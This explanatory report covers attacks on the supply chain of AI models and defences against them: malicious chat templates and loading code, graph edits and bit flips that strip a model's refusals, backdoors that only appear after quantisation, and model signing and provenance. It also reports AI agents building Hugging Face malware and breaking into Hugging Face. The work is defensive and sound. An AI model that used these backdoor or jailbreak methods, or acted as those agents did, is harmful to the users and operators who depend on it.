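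Hugging Face had counted 2,428 downloads of the five models by November 27. The three aimed at agents accounted for 482 of these, according to ThreatRoundup's figures for each model. Düzgün notes that the number of downloads is not the number of people affected, although the title of the post refers to "victims". Some people downloaded the Mir2k models before their templates became dangerous, and others presumably never ran the command. Nobody has published a count of infected machines.

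One researcher did the scan, and the press reports mostly summarise it. The best confirmation is the report by Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, that Hugging Face disabled all five repositories for breaching its content policy, by which time the download count had reached 2,807. A copy of one of the timdedid models was still available from the library of Ollama, another program for running models. Faisal quotes no statement from Hugging Face, but the removals suggest that the company agreed about these five models. They are weak evidence about whether the scan missed others.

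Five models in 3.27 million is a very low rate, but the true rate may be higher because a scan can recognise only the patterns it looks for. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* describes several ways to hide a malicious condition from a scanner. Examining templates and leftover data also can't detect a backdoor in the weights.

### Code that runs when a model loads

A poisoned template works by giving the model instructions, so it succeeds only if the model follows them. Code in the package acts on the machine directly, with whatever permissions the loading program has.

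The oldest method uses pickle, Python's standard format for saving objects to a file. A pickle file lists steps for rebuilding the saved objects, and those steps can include calls to Python functions, so loading the file means running instructions that its author chose. Many developers have used pickle to store model weights, so loading a file that appears to hold only numbers can open a connection to an attacker before the program has read any of the weights.

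Scanners look for dangerous calls in pickle files, but attackers have found ways to evade them. Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* (2025) describes two models found by the security company ReversingLabs. The attackers used an unusual compression format and deliberately broke the pickle data partway through. Hugging Face's scanner reported an error at the break and didn't flag the dangerous calls, although Python would have executed those calls before reaching the break. The models had apparently been online for more than eight months. Hugging Face removed them and improved the scanner. Since version 2.6, PyTorch, the most widely used library for training and running models, has by default refused to run arbitrary code from such files.

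Custom model code is harder to eliminate because it has a legitimate purpose. A developer who invents a new kind of model may publish it before the standard libraries support it, so the package includes Python files that define how the model works. The `trust_remote_code` setting controls whether the library may run these files, and users are supposed to turn it on only after reading the code.

In 2026 the security company Zafran showed that this safeguard could fail in Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image-generation models, which has about seven million downloads a month. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*, the library fetched a model in two requests. It checked the configuration from the first request for custom code, but loaded the code after the second. An attacker who changed the repository between the two requests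 could pass the check with a harmless version and then have the library run a malicious one.

The gap lasted about 0.3 seconds in Zafran's tests and existed only on a first download, so hitting any particular victim would be hard. But an attacker who controlled a popular repository could briefly publish the malicious version and then restore the original, and would probably hit someone. Other flaws did not depend on timing. In one, the check and the loader used different rules to decide which file counted as custom code, so the loader could run a file that the check had ignored. In another, the check did not run when the model came from a local copy.

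Hugging Face fixed the identified flaws on May 1, in version 0.38.0, by moving the check to when the library loads the code. Zafran also reported a similar flaw in Transformers, Hugging Face's library for language models, and said the company had acknowledged it. The general problem is familiar in computer security. A check protects only the copy it examined, so the program has to load that copy rather than fetch the code again.

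On November 24, 2026, the security company JFrog caught an attacker using several of these routes together. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises JFrog's findings. A new account published a model described as a tuned version of a small Llama model. If the user had allowed custom code, the model's configuration made the loading software run malicious Python files before it read any weights. Two pickle files contained the same code, and the chat template was written to break out of the restricted environment in which well-designed software runs templates. The malicious code searched for passwords and access keys and uploaded what it found to the attacker's repository on Hugging Face.

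JFrog concluded with high confidence that an AI agent had built and uploaded the package. The agent tested the package on its own machine 14 seconds after uploading it, which published the agent's own keys. Five hours later the same account uploaded another model that contained only code and no weights. Hugging Face's scanners gave no warning. The package had no pickle file, so a pickle scanner would have had nothing to examine. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog knew of no real victims.

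Datasets can carry code in much the same way. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 used a malicious dataset. Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breached by autonomous AI agent* (2026) reported that Hugging Face had so far found no evidence of tampering with public models.

### Malware delivery and changed behaviour

Several of these attacks target people who download models but don't try to change how a model behaves. In JFrog's case, the model was only a way to deliver malicious code. The same is true of the fake OpenAI Privacy Filter, whose script fetched its next command from a public text-sharing site. As The Hacker News points out, this let the attackers switch to different malware without changing the repository. Even by verifying the checksum of every file in it, the victim could not have known what would run.

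Some campaigns hardly involve a model. TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* covers another JFrog investigation from the same month, which found that attackers had created at least 3,501 demonstration pages on Hugging Face to lead gamers toward password-stealing software. They also set up 201 model repositories, some empty. Counting these pages and repositories as tampered models would inflate estimates of how common tampering is.

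The distinction also affects which defences can work. If a package contains malicious loading code, a behavioural test might show the model behaving normally, but the code would have infected the test machine before the first question. Blocking unexpected network connections would help against that code, but not against a template that makes a coding agent write a subtle flaw into a login check, because the agent can do that without contacting anyone.

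The two kinds of attack can also be combined. Mir2k's template changed what the model wrote to get malware running, and timdedid's did the same through an agent's tools. Conversely, code that runs during loading could alter the weights after the program has read them from a genuine file.

### Editing the graph

Running a model takes both its weights and instructions for using them, such as which numbers to multiply, which to add, and which layer receives the result. The full set of operations and the connections between them is the computational graph. Many packages leave out the graph and rely on the loading software, which has code for building each common type of model. Others include the graph, so an attacker can add operations to it. These include packages in the ONNX format, which many companies use to move models between different software and hardware.

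Schulz, Kawasaki and Ring (2025), in *ShadowLogic*, used this to build a backdoor that switches off a model's refusals. They ran 100 harmless and 100 harmful prompts through the model and recorded its internal state at each layer. They then averaged the states for each set and took the difference at the layer where it was largest, which gave them a direction associated with refusing. They added operations to the graph that check for the trigger and, if it is present, subtract that direction's contribution as the text passes through the layers. To hide the condition, they wrote it as a matrix multiplication, an operation already common in a language model's graph.

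These attacks needed no retraining and left the original weights unchanged. On harmful requests from AdvBench, the attack success rate rose from 0% to 62% for Phi-3 and to 70% for Llama 3.2 3B. The altered models took about 1.2% longer to respond, or roughly 5 milliseconds, which few users would notice. The other evidence for stealth is rather limited. Schulz and colleagues say ordinary answers looked the same as before, but they don't report accuracy on normal inputs or the rate of false activation, both of which the BadEngram study measured.

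They suggest that such a backdoor might survive later fine-tuning, because fine-tuning changes the weights but not the added operations. Earlier work found this in an image-recognition network, but they did not test it on language models.

They also say that traditional model checksums are ineffective against this attack, but that is true only of checksums computed from the weights alone. A checksum of the whole ONNX file would change, because the attack adds new operations and the numbers that describe the refusal direction. However, large ONNX models often keep their weights in a separate file, and someone who checked only that file would find that its checksum still matched. They recommend also hashing or signing the complete graph, and keeping a public registry of hashes for trusted releases.

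### Backdoors that compression switches on

Quantisation saves space by rounding a model's weights. If a format can store only multiples of 0.1, every weight from 0.26 to 0.34 becomes 0.3. Many full-precision models therefore turn into the same compressed model, even though they may behave differently before rounding. An attacker can look for one that behaves well before rounding and badly afterwards.

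Egashira, Vero and colleagues showed how to make a model that misbehaves only after compression in *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024). The attacker first trains a model to misbehave and works out its compressed form. For each weight, the attacker then calculates the range of values that would round to the same result. Finally, the attacker retrains the full-precision model to behave normally, moving any weight that leaves its range back inside. The finished model looks harmless in tests, but anyone who compresses it with the expected method recreates the malicious version.

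The 2024 attack worked on simpler quantisation methods, where the ranges are easy to calculate. The methods used for GGUF files choose the rounding scale for each block of weights by searching for a good fit, so changing one weight can shift the ranges of its neighbours. *Mind the Gap* (2025), by largely the same group, solved this problem by using the rounding errors to estimate how far each weight could safely move. Both attacks could make the compressed models write insecure code, insert chosen content into their answers or refuse harmless requests.

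In the coding company's case, the volunteer who compressed the model could be honest. The attacker would be whoever released the full-precision version, perhaps someone offering an improved variant of a well-known model. The company could confirm that the volunteer compressed the published file with standard tools, read a favourable safety evaluation of that file, and still be running a compressed model that nobody had evaluated.

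The attack depends on the attacker predicting how people will compress the model. It also depends on the weights staying within narrow ranges, so adding a little random noise to them before compression can disrupt it, as the 2024 paper proposed. But the noise could make the model slightly worse, and whoever compresses it would need some reason to suspect a problem.

### What safetensors and GGUF prevent

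Hugging Face introduced safetensors as a replacement for pickle. A safetensors file contains the weights and a short description of their names, shapes and positions, with no code to execute. GGUF doesn't use pickle either, but a GGUF file contains much more than a safetensors file. Both formats prevent some of the attacks above, but not all of them.

| Mechanism | Safetensors | GGUF |
|---|---|---|
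| Pickle code that runs when software reads the weights | Blocked | Blocked |
| Data hidden after the weights | Blocked, because the loader rejects a file with unexplained extra bytes | Open, because engines ignore anything after the weights |
| Poisoned chat template | Open, usually in a separate file | Open, inside the same file |
| Custom Python code for the model | Open if the user allows it | Engines such as llama.cpp don't use it, but a repository can still include scripts |
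| Edited graph | The file stores no graph, though custom code can have the same effect | The file stores no graph, so the engine builds it |
| Behaviour that compression switches on | Can hold the harmless-looking original | Can hold the compressed version that misbehaves |
| Backdoor trained into the weights | Open | Open |

A safetensors file is designed to be safe to read, but the model it contains may still behave harmfully. The format also doesn't protect the configuration and template, which software normally reads from separate files stored next to the weights, so a manifest has to list every file. A GGUF file holds the weights and template together, so one checksum covers both. However, once a volunteer has compressed the model, the developer's own checksum can't be used to verify the new file.

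Reading a GGUF file also carries risk. In 2024, a flaw in llama-cpp-python, a popular tool for running these files from Python, let a malicious template execute code on the machine because the tool rendered templates without restrictions. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* notes that fixing this flaw did not stop templates that only add instructions for the model, since templates are meant to add text.

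The company's engineers could avoid several of these problems by downloading the developer's safetensors files and compressing the model themselves. They would then know where the template came from, and nobody could have attached a trojan to the end of the file. They would still have to test the compressed version before giving it to the agent, because a backdoor can be designed to appear only after compression.

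## Changing the model in memory while it runs

When the coding company's server starts, the loading software copies the agent's weights from the file the engineers checked into the memory of a GPU, the kind of processor that does most of a language model's arithmetic. The model then answers every request from that copy, perhaps for weeks, until someone restarts it. If an attacker changes the copy, the file on disk is unchanged, so its checksum still matches.

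An administrator of the rented server, or malware with an administrator's rights, can write directly to the memory that holds the model. An attack called Rowhammer changes memory that the attacker has no permission to write to.

### What one flipped bit can do

Computer memory stores each bit as a small electric charge, in cells arranged in rows. If a program accesses one row many thousands of times within a few hundredths of a second, charge leaks from the neighbouring rows and a bit there can flip. The program accesses only its own rows, but the flipped bit may be part of another program's data. Modern memory chips detect rows under heavy use and refresh their neighbours, though researchers have repeatedly found access patterns that get around this.

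The damage depends on which bit flips. Developers often store weights as 16-bit floating-point numbers, with one bit for the sign, five for the exponent and ten for the fraction:

> value = ± (1 + fraction) × 2^(stored exponent − 15)

The number 0.5 is 1 × 2^(−1), so its fraction is 0 and its stored exponent is 14, or 01110 in binary. Flipping the top exponent bit gives 11110, or 30, so the value becomes 2^15.

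| Bit flipped in 0.5 | New value |
|---|---|
| Lowest fraction bit | about 0.5005 |
| Top fraction bit | 0.75 |
| Sign bit | −0.5 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1 |
| Top exponent bit | 32,768 |

Each layer of a network multiplies its inputs by its weights and adds up the products. Most weights are well below 1, so a single weight of 32,768 can dominate the sum. Later layers receive nearly the same huge values whatever the input, so the network can no longer distinguish between inputs.

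Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, demonstrated this on an Nvidia RTX A6000, a workstation card that cloud companies also rent out. They found only eight bits they could flip in the four banks (sections of memory) they tested, and used four of those bits against five image-recognition models. Two of the four lined up with the top exponent bit of a weight. Flipping either one cut accuracy from between 57% and 80% to about 0.1%, the score expected from random guessing among 1,000 categories. The other two lined up with fraction bits, and flipping them changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points.

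These figures are the worst results from 50 attempts per model, each hitting a different weight, but with one of the damaging bits, eight attempts were enough to destroy over 99% of the models' accuracy on average. An earlier study, *Terminal Brain Damage*, had predicted this kind of collapse by editing bits in simulation. GPUHammer showed that a program could cause it on a real GPU.

### Choosing bits to steer a language model

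An agent that produces nonsense will soon attract attention. Steering it towards one particular behaviour is much harder than breaking it, because the attacker has to find a set of bits to change that will produce that behaviour and leave everything else working.

*PrisonBreak* (Coalson, Woo and colleagues, 2024) searched for bits that, when flipped, would make language models stop refusing harmful requests. Each flip changes the effect of the others, so the program chose one bit, flipped it, and then searched the altered model for the next. Even after the researchers had made the search about 20 times faster, finding 25 bits in a model with 7 billion weights took about nine days on one GPU.

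The first experiment edited the chosen bits directly, without Rowhammer. Flipping 5 to 25 bits in each of ten open-weight models produced harmful answers to between 80% and 98% of test requests. The second experiment used real Rowhammer on an A6000 GPU to attack five models, which then gave harmful answers to between 69% and 91% of requests. Accuracy on ordinary tasks fell by an average of 2.3 percentage points in the first experiment and 3.3 in the second.

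It's a little surprising that the hardware results were so close to those from direct editing, which can change any bit in the model. The researchers had found only ten flippable bits on the card, and they used two of them, placing different weights there in turn. Both lined up with a weight's top exponent bit, and flips of that kind had ruined the image models. The search avoids this by rejecting flips that damage ordinary output too much. Choosing tiny weights probably helps too, since the same flip turns 0.0001 into about 6.6 but 0.5 into 32,768.

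Researchers have also flipped bits to plant backdoors, which is a different attack from removing a model's refusals. Coalson and colleagues say that most earlier work concerned image classifiers and that the largest model attacked had 87 million weights. Planting a hidden trigger in a large coding model by changing only a few bits would go considerably further.

### From a few bits to all of GPU memory

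By early April 2026, three teams had shown that a flipped bit can give an attacker access to the rest of the card's memory. A GPU keeps its page tables, which record which parts of memory each program may use, in the same memory as the programs' data. The attacker flips a bit in an entry for their own program so that it points to another page table. The program can then rewrite its own permissions and change the rest of the memory without further use of Rowhammer.

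*GDDRHammer*, by Hu, Brown and colleagues, tested 25 GPUs and found nearly all of the A6000s vulnerable. Its attack produced an average of 129 bit flips per memory bank, compared with two in GPUHammer. GeForge, an attack from another team, corrupts the page directory, the index that points to the page tables. Tom's Hardware reports that GeForge flipped 1,171 bits on an RTX 3060, a consumer card, and 202 on an A6000.

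Both attacks can also reach the host computer's main memory, but only if its owner has left the IOMMU off. The IOMMU is hardware that limits which parts of main memory a device can access. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) reports that the third attack, GPUBreach, gains full administrator access even with the IOMMU on.

*GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) also shows that checking only the weights can miss an attack. The researchers changed one branch instruction in Nvidia's mathematics library while the library's code was in GPU memory. The accuracy of five image models fell to about 0.1%, although every weight was still correct. Their running time changed by less than 7%, so a slowdown wouldn't have revealed the attack.

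With that much access, an attacker could presumably overwrite the weights with a backdoored set prepared in advance, such as the 43 million weights that ProjectDiscovery retrained. This is an inference from what the GPUBreach team could write to, as they did not demonstrate planting a backdoor. They used their access to steal cryptographic keys, copy a language model's weights and ruin accuracy.

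### What the attacker needs

The attacker has to run a program on the same GPU as the model. GPUHammer and PrisonBreak assume that a cloud provider lets several customers take turns on one card while their data stays in its memory. The page-table attacks don't need a second customer, because any program with ordinary permission to use the GPU can carry them out. The coding company's agent, for example, runs tests from repositories. If those tests run on the machine that hosts the model and have access to the GPU, a malicious test could attack the agent's own weights.

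The type of memory matters too. Most of the successful attacks were on Nvidia workstation cards from the Ampere generation with GDDR6 memory. GPUThor, which described a stronger attack in August 2026, found no flips on the cards it tested with newer GDDR6, GDDR6X or HBM, the stacked memory in server GPUs such as the A100 and H100. This is encouraging for developers of the largest models, but it may only mean that nobody has yet found the right access pattern. According to the GPUBreach paper, Nvidia's security notice suggests that several generations after Ampere may be affected.

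An attacker needs to know little about a model to ruin it, but to steer it they must know its weights, which are public for an open model, and get the right ones stored in memory bits that can be flipped. GPUHammer and PrisonBreak solved the placement problem by relying on a popular memory manager that reuses freed memory predictably. PrisonBreak also needed the server to swap idle models out of GPU memory and back.

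Private fine-tuning offers some protection, but perhaps less than the company hopes. When Coalson and colleagues found bits to change in one version of a model and changed the same bits in a version with further safety training, the attack succeeded 70% of the time. The rate was 49% between two models that shared only their architecture and original training, and below 20% between less closely related models. An attacker who identified the base model under the company's adapter would already know most of what is in memory.

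### Error-correcting memory

Error-correcting memory, or ECC, stores extra check bits alongside the data. On the A6000, one byte of check bits appears to protect each 16 bytes. The hardware can repair any single flipped bit in that block and can detect, but not repair, two. Three flips can look like a single error somewhere else, in which case the hardware changes the wrong bit and reports the error as corrected.

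ECC takes up about 6% of the card's memory. In the GPUHammer tests it slowed machine-learning programs by 3% to 10%, and some cloud providers leave it off by default. All the GPU attacks described so far assume ECC is off. Nvidia had recommended turning it on, which was reasonable advice when the known attacks could flip only a few scattered bits.

The attack in *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) flips far more bits by accessing the rows next to its target much more intensively than the decoy rows that distract the chip's defences. With ECC off, the researchers measured between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four models of card, so several flips often landed close together. With ECC on, the paper shows the attack giving administrator access only on the A6000, since the researchers rented the other three cards from a provider that didn't let them enable ECC. The Next Web's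 *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* nevertheless says that the attack gives this access on all four with ECC on.

On the A6000 with ECC on, they caused 94 errors that the hardware detected but couldn't repair, and one silent error that it "repaired" wrongly. The silent error let them take over the host computer, even with the IOMMU on. They also took over the host using detected errors, because the GPU keeps running for about 10 milliseconds before it shuts down, but this required the IOMMU to be off. Finding suitable bits took four days, and the final attack took under two minutes.

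So ECC no longer reliably protects the machine, but it still prevents most silent changes to the weights. With ECC off, the same card produced 57,247 flips in four banks, any of which could have altered a model without warning. With ECC on, a comparable effort produced one silent change. The detected errors crashed the GPU about once an hour, which is disruptive, but a crash also wipes the altered copy from memory. The bigger danger is that an attacker who has gained administrator access can change the model when the server loads it again.

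An attack can also cause a sudden rise in corrected errors, which GPUThor (Lin et al.) suggests administrators watch for. However, the counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors, and silent errors don't trigger the mechanism that retires faulty rows.

### Keeping other programs away

The company could rent a whole GPU, so that no other customer's program runs on it. If it has to share one, Nvidia's Multi-Instance GPU feature divides the memory so that customers don't have data in the same bank. Nvidia's confidential computing mode, a form of trusted execution environment, assigns the entire GPU to one protected virtual machine. The GPUHammer paper concludes that both arrangements block its attack on another customer's model. The later GPUBreach paper lists the effect of its own attack under either arrangement as unknown.

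Neither arrangement protects against hostile code that the company runs itself, so the agent's tests should run on a separate machine, or at least without access to the GPU.

Another possible defence, weight clipping, limits how far a weight can move from its normal range. When Coalson and colleagues tested it on three models, the average success rate of their attack fell from 87% to 10%. The rate rose to 70% when the attacker knew about the limit and searched for bit flips that stayed within it.

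### Re-checking the weights in memory

A model's weights don't normally change while it answers requests, so software can hash them in memory and hash them again later. If the hashes differ, the server can stop the agent and reload the model from a verified file. Reloading undoes the kind of change made in PrisonBreak, but the memory still has bits that can be flipped, so the attacker can try again.

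A hash of the weights in memory won't necessarily match the file's checksum, because loading software may convert the weights or spread them over several GPUs. The server could calculate a new reference hash straight after loading, but if malicious loading code had already altered the weights, that hash would match the altered model. It is safer to calculate the reference hash in advance on a separate, trusted machine.

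The GPUHammer paper by Lin and colleagues mentions checksums as a defence that others have proposed against bit flips, but gives no results for them on a GPU. Their main weakness is the time between checks. If the server checks every ten minutes, a change at a random moment goes unnoticed for five minutes on average and ten at most, plus the time the check takes. More frequent checks shorten the delay but use memory bandwidth that the model needs.

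Ten minutes is long enough for the agent to do harm, since it could approve a flawed change to the payment code within seconds. Reloading the model wouldn't undo the approval. The company could limit the harm by holding important actions until the next check passes. An attack that flips many bits one after another is more likely to be caught, because a check may run before it finishes. The attacker would then have to start again.

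Re-checking is much weaker against an attacker who can write anywhere in memory. They could restore the original weights just before each check, or alter the program that does the checking. They could also change the library code instead of the weights, as in GPUBreach, so the check would have to cover that code too.

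## Checksums, signatures and provenance: what each one proves

Checking a model for changes, on disk or in memory, means comparing digests. A digest is a short, fixed-length value that a cryptographic hash function computes from a file of any size. SHA-256, the usual choice for models, returns a 256-bit digest, normally written as 64 hexadecimal characters. The same file always gives the same digest, and changing a single bit of a 100-gigabyte file gives a digest that looks unrelated to the old one.

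There are far more possible files than digests, so some different files must share a digest. A digest still protects an approved file because it is very hard to find another file with the same digest, a property cryptographers call second-preimage resistance. An attacker who tried files at random would need about 2^256 attempts. A known shortcut for very long files cuts that to about 2^225 for a 100-gigabyte file, which would still take around 10^42 years at a billion billion attempts a second.

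An attacker who writes both files has an easier job. They could prepare a harmless file and a malicious one with the same digest, submit the harmless one for approval and swap them later. Creating such a pair takes about 2^128 attempts with SHA-256, which is also infeasible. But researchers have created different files with matching digests using the older functions MD5 and SHA-1, so a company shouldn't accept digests made with those.

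### A checksum beside the file

Suppose the hub lists a digest next to the model that the coding company downloads, and the engineers compare it with the hash of their copy. This catches a corrupted download, and it catches tampering by a mirror site if the digest came from the original page. It fails against an attacker who has taken over the developer's account on the hub, because that attacker can upload an altered file and replace the listed digest with one that matches.

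The company needs a reference that the attacker can't replace, and a digital signature provides one. The developer keeps a private key and publishes the matching public key. Signing software uses the private key and the data to produce a signature, which anyone with the public key can check. The attacker can still swap the file or delete the signature, but without the private key they can't make a new signature that passes the check.

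The company still has to know which public key belongs to the developer. This is an easier problem, because a key can stay the same across many releases and the company only has to obtain it once, but it needs some care. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* tells users to download NVIDIA's public certificate from NGC, the same catalogue that supplies the model and its signature. An attacker who controlled the whole catalogue could presumably give a first-time user a fake model with a matching signature and certificate. The check would fail for a user who had saved the real certificate earlier. NVIDIA also recommends checking the digest of the verification tool, which is sensible because a fake tool could report success for any file.

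### Signing and verifying a model package

In *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, recommends using one signature over a manifest of the whole package instead of signing each file separately. CoSAI warns that separate signatures let the files get out of sync and leave users with many checks to run.

The OpenSSF Model Signing format, or OMS, works this way. Engineers from Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer developed it under the Open Source Security Foundation. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025), in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, announced the software in April 2025, and Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, described the format that June. To sign a model, the developer's software does the following:

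1. It hashes every file in the package, including the configuration, tokenizer and chat template as well as the weights.
2. It writes a manifest that pairs each file with its digest, in a standard layout, so that the same package always gives the same manifest.
3. It signs the manifest.
4. It saves the manifest, the signature and the material for checking them in a separate file, and leaves the model's own files untouched.

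Keeping the signature separate means that it works the same way for safetensors, GGUF or any future format. The company's software then verifies the package:

1. It checks that the signer is someone the company has decided to accept.
2. It checks the signature on the manifest.
3. It hashes every file on disk again.
4. It compares the results with the manifest and rejects the package if any file is missing, extra or changed.

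Checking the signer's identity is essential but easy to skip. Anyone can sign a malicious package with their own key, and the signature will be valid. IBM, which signs its Granite models, tells users to confirm that the signature came from a specific IBM email address.

Rejecting extra files matters because the software that loads the model might also load a Python script that the developer never listed. But it also means that an engineer could cause a false alarm by saving notes in the model's folder. IBM warns users to make sure they haven't added, removed or modified anything in their local copy.

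Suppose the company downloads the developer's original safetensors files, eight shards that together hold the model's weights. An attacker has changed three tensors (blocks of weights) in shard 5 and nothing else. The digests below are invented and shortened.

| File | Digest in the signed manifest | Digest of the company's copy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shard 4 | 9c41… | 9c41… | Match |
| Shard 5 | 27be… | e80d… | Changed |
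| Shard 6 | d315… | d315… | Match |
| Chat template | 51fa… | 51fa… | Match |

One mismatched digest is enough to reject the package. The attacker can't hide the mismatch by editing the manifest, because the manifest's signature would then fail. Even a well-hidden backdoor changes the digest as thoroughly as random damage would.

### The verifier built for BadEngram

Fogel and colleagues tested a verifier that uses a signed manifest to tie an approved version of a model to the digest of every shard. They ran it on the full checkpoint of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and on a version in which they had planted a backdoor. It accepted the original, rejected the altered version, and flagged exactly the six tensors that the attack had changed. A shard's digest can't show which tensors inside it differ, so they must have used a finer comparison to identify them, such as the tensor-by-tensor hashing they describe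 elsewhere in the paper.

The mathematics predicts this result, and the researchers did not try to get their attack past the verifier. The more useful lesson is that the manifest has to cover the whole model, because checking only the backbone or only the memory table would have missed the attack.

Some models of this type may keep the memory in a separate file. The manifest then has to link that file to its backbone, or an attacker could pair a genuine backbone with the wrong memory. Fogel and colleagues expect companies to guard the backbone closely but treat the memory as routine data that automated jobs may rewrite, which would make the memory the easier target.

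A signature check can't detect a model that was already malicious when its developer signed it, a compromise of the signing or build systems, or a change made to the model after the check.

### Signing without a long-lived key

A private key that a developer uses for years is worth stealing, because whoever has it can sign anything in the developer's name. Sigstore, an open-source project, avoids this by making a new key for each signature. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains how this works for models:

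1. The developer, or the automated training job, proves its identity through an existing login service.
2. Sigstore's certificate authority issues a certificate that links that identity to a new public key. The certificate lasts just long enough to sign one model.
3. The software signs the model and no longer needs the private key.
4. The signature and certificate go into a public log, and the developer publishes proof of the log entry along with the model.

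Although the certificate expired soon after signing, a user can still verify the model years later because the log entry shows that the signature was made while the certificate was valid.

The log also lets a developer look for signatures it never authorised. Sigstore presents this as a way to stop a rogue insider from releasing models as if the company had signed them. Google goes further, arguing that because anyone can audit the log, every user is sure to get the same model. Both claims are a bit too strong, because someone who controls a valid identity could sign two versions of a model and send one to a single victim. The log would contain both entries, but someone would have to check it to notice them.

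With "keyless" signing, an attacker who takes over the developer's or the training job's account can get a genuine certificate without stealing a key. Keyless signing is still an improvement, because the attacker has to act while they have access and leaves a public record. OMS also supports ordinary keys and certificates, which companies need if their servers can't reach the public log.

### Unchanged, approved, and made in a certain way

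People often treat "verified" as a single property, but a model can pass one of these checks and fail another.

| Claim | Evidence for it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| This file is unchanged | Its digest matches a reference digest | Who chose the reference, and whether the original was any good |
| This party approved it | A valid signature from an accepted identity | Whether that party knew what was in the model |
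| It was made in this way | A signed record of the data, code, base model and build steps | Whether the record is true, and whether the ingredients were clean |

CoSAI includes an identity in every claim instead of treating approval separately. An integrity claim gives a model's digest, a provenance claim gives the process and inputs that produced the model, and a property claim might give a test score. Each ends with "as attested by identity A". The signature prevents anyone else from altering A's statement without detection, but it doesn't make the statement true. If A lied, people can trust A less in future, but that doesn't undo what a company's agent has already done using a bad model.

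Provenance is most developed for ordinary software. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a framework for recording how a program was built and grading how far the record can be trusted. According to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026), a SLSA record covers who or what ran the build, its instructions and settings, and the digests of all its inputs. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues apply the same scheme to models, where the inputs are datasets, training code, software libraries and often an earlier model.

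Unlike a signature alone, a record like that would let the coding company check whether its model had been trained on a public dataset that researchers later found to be poisoned. It would also show, before anyone installed an "improved" model, whether that model descended from an unknown base. But the record doesn't show whether a dataset is poisoned, so it helps only once somebody knows which ingredients are bad. It is also only as reliable as the system that writes it, which is why guides to SLSA stress automated build services that resist tampering. When CoSAI's paper came out in September 2025, the OMS software did not yet support signed provenance but aimed to in future releases.

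A signature proves different things depending on when the model was signed and who signed it. CoSAI recommends signing as soon as training ends, because an insider could change the model before publication, and suggests signing again at publication. NVIDIA signs its models just before publishing them in the catalogue, so its signature covers everything afterwards but not the steps between training and release. One of NVIDIA's examples of a signed model is Llama 3.1, which Meta developed, and that signature shows that NVIDIA published the package but not that Meta approved it.

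### Fine-tuned and compressed copies

Every intentional change to a model also breaks its signature, so CoSAI says that whoever fine-tunes or quantises a model must sign the new version. The coding company should therefore verify the base model, train its adapter, and sign a manifest that lists both. A signature on the adapter alone wouldn't show which base model the company had approved it for.

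A model is harder to verify when an unknown volunteer has compressed it. The volunteer can sign the compressed file, but the signature only proves who compressed it. A dishonest volunteer could add a backdoor and still produce a valid signature. To show that the file is a faithful copy of the developer's model, somebody has to repeat the compression and get the same digest.

Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, measured how often outsiders could do this. They took the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026 and excluded two that contained no weights file. None of the other 198 recorded everything needed to repeat the compression. Debian, a widely used version of Linux, has made over 96% of its software packages reproducible in this sense.

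The zero is partly due to the file format. Liu and Tsai required a record of the software environment used to compress the model, and GGUF has no field for it. For 148 of the 198, the full-precision weights and any calibration data were publicly available. Liu and Tsai also point out that at least three of the files match if the person checking guesses the right environment.

They then tried to rebuild eight compressed files from four repositories, all by the same publisher. With only the published information, one matched. Seven matched on a standard PC processor once the researchers had supplied two missing details: the precision the publisher had used for each tensor, and a compiler setting that controls how the machine rounds *a* × *b* + *c*. Some processors round once, at the end, while others also round after the multiplication. This tiny difference can make the compression program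 choose a different scale for a block of weights, which changes the stored numbers and therefore the digest.

Fixing that setting made the tested machines agree, and it had no measurable effect on the one model whose quality Liu and Tsai checked. But when they recomputed the calibration data from the same text, none of its 186 entries matched exactly, so the publisher has to supply the original file.

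Tolerating small differences would be simpler but could let an attacker hide changes among them. In Liu and Tsai's tests, random changes to up to about 0.2% of the weights could pass as ordinary rounding differences, and a more targeted edit escaped their statistical test. BadEngram changed a much smaller share of its model, but its edits were concentrated in one place and may have been large enough to stand out.

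An exact match would also not protect against an original that someone designed to misbehave after compression, because even a rebuild done without tampering would reproduce the misbehaviour. If the coding company compresses the developer's signed files itself, it should record the settings and sign the result.

### How long hashing takes

Hashing means reading every byte, so people worry about the delay for very large models. Kliukovkin (2026) measured this delay in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, using files the size of a 70-billion-weight model.

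| Method for 140 GB | Time | Extra time |
|---|---|---|
| Download only | 37 minutes | – |
| Hash while downloading | 37 minutes | under 0.1% |
| Download, then hash | 57 minutes | 53% |

One processor core could hash the data faster than it arrived, so hashing during the download added almost no time. The separate check was slow because the machine had to read the whole file from disk again. These times come from a single server with a fairly slow disk and will differ elsewhere, but there is little reason to skip the check on a new download.

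Intel has proposed hashing models on the GPU. Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, say that a conventional processor takes several minutes to hash a 100-gigabyte model and that their method takes seconds. They also estimate that a conventional processor would take 50 to 100 hours to check 10,000 models of 50 gigabytes each. These figures don't fit together very well, because the second implies that a conventional processor would hash 100 gigabytes in about 35 to 70 seconds. The claimed improvement from minutes to seconds is best read as a rough estimate of the likely gain, not a benchmark result.

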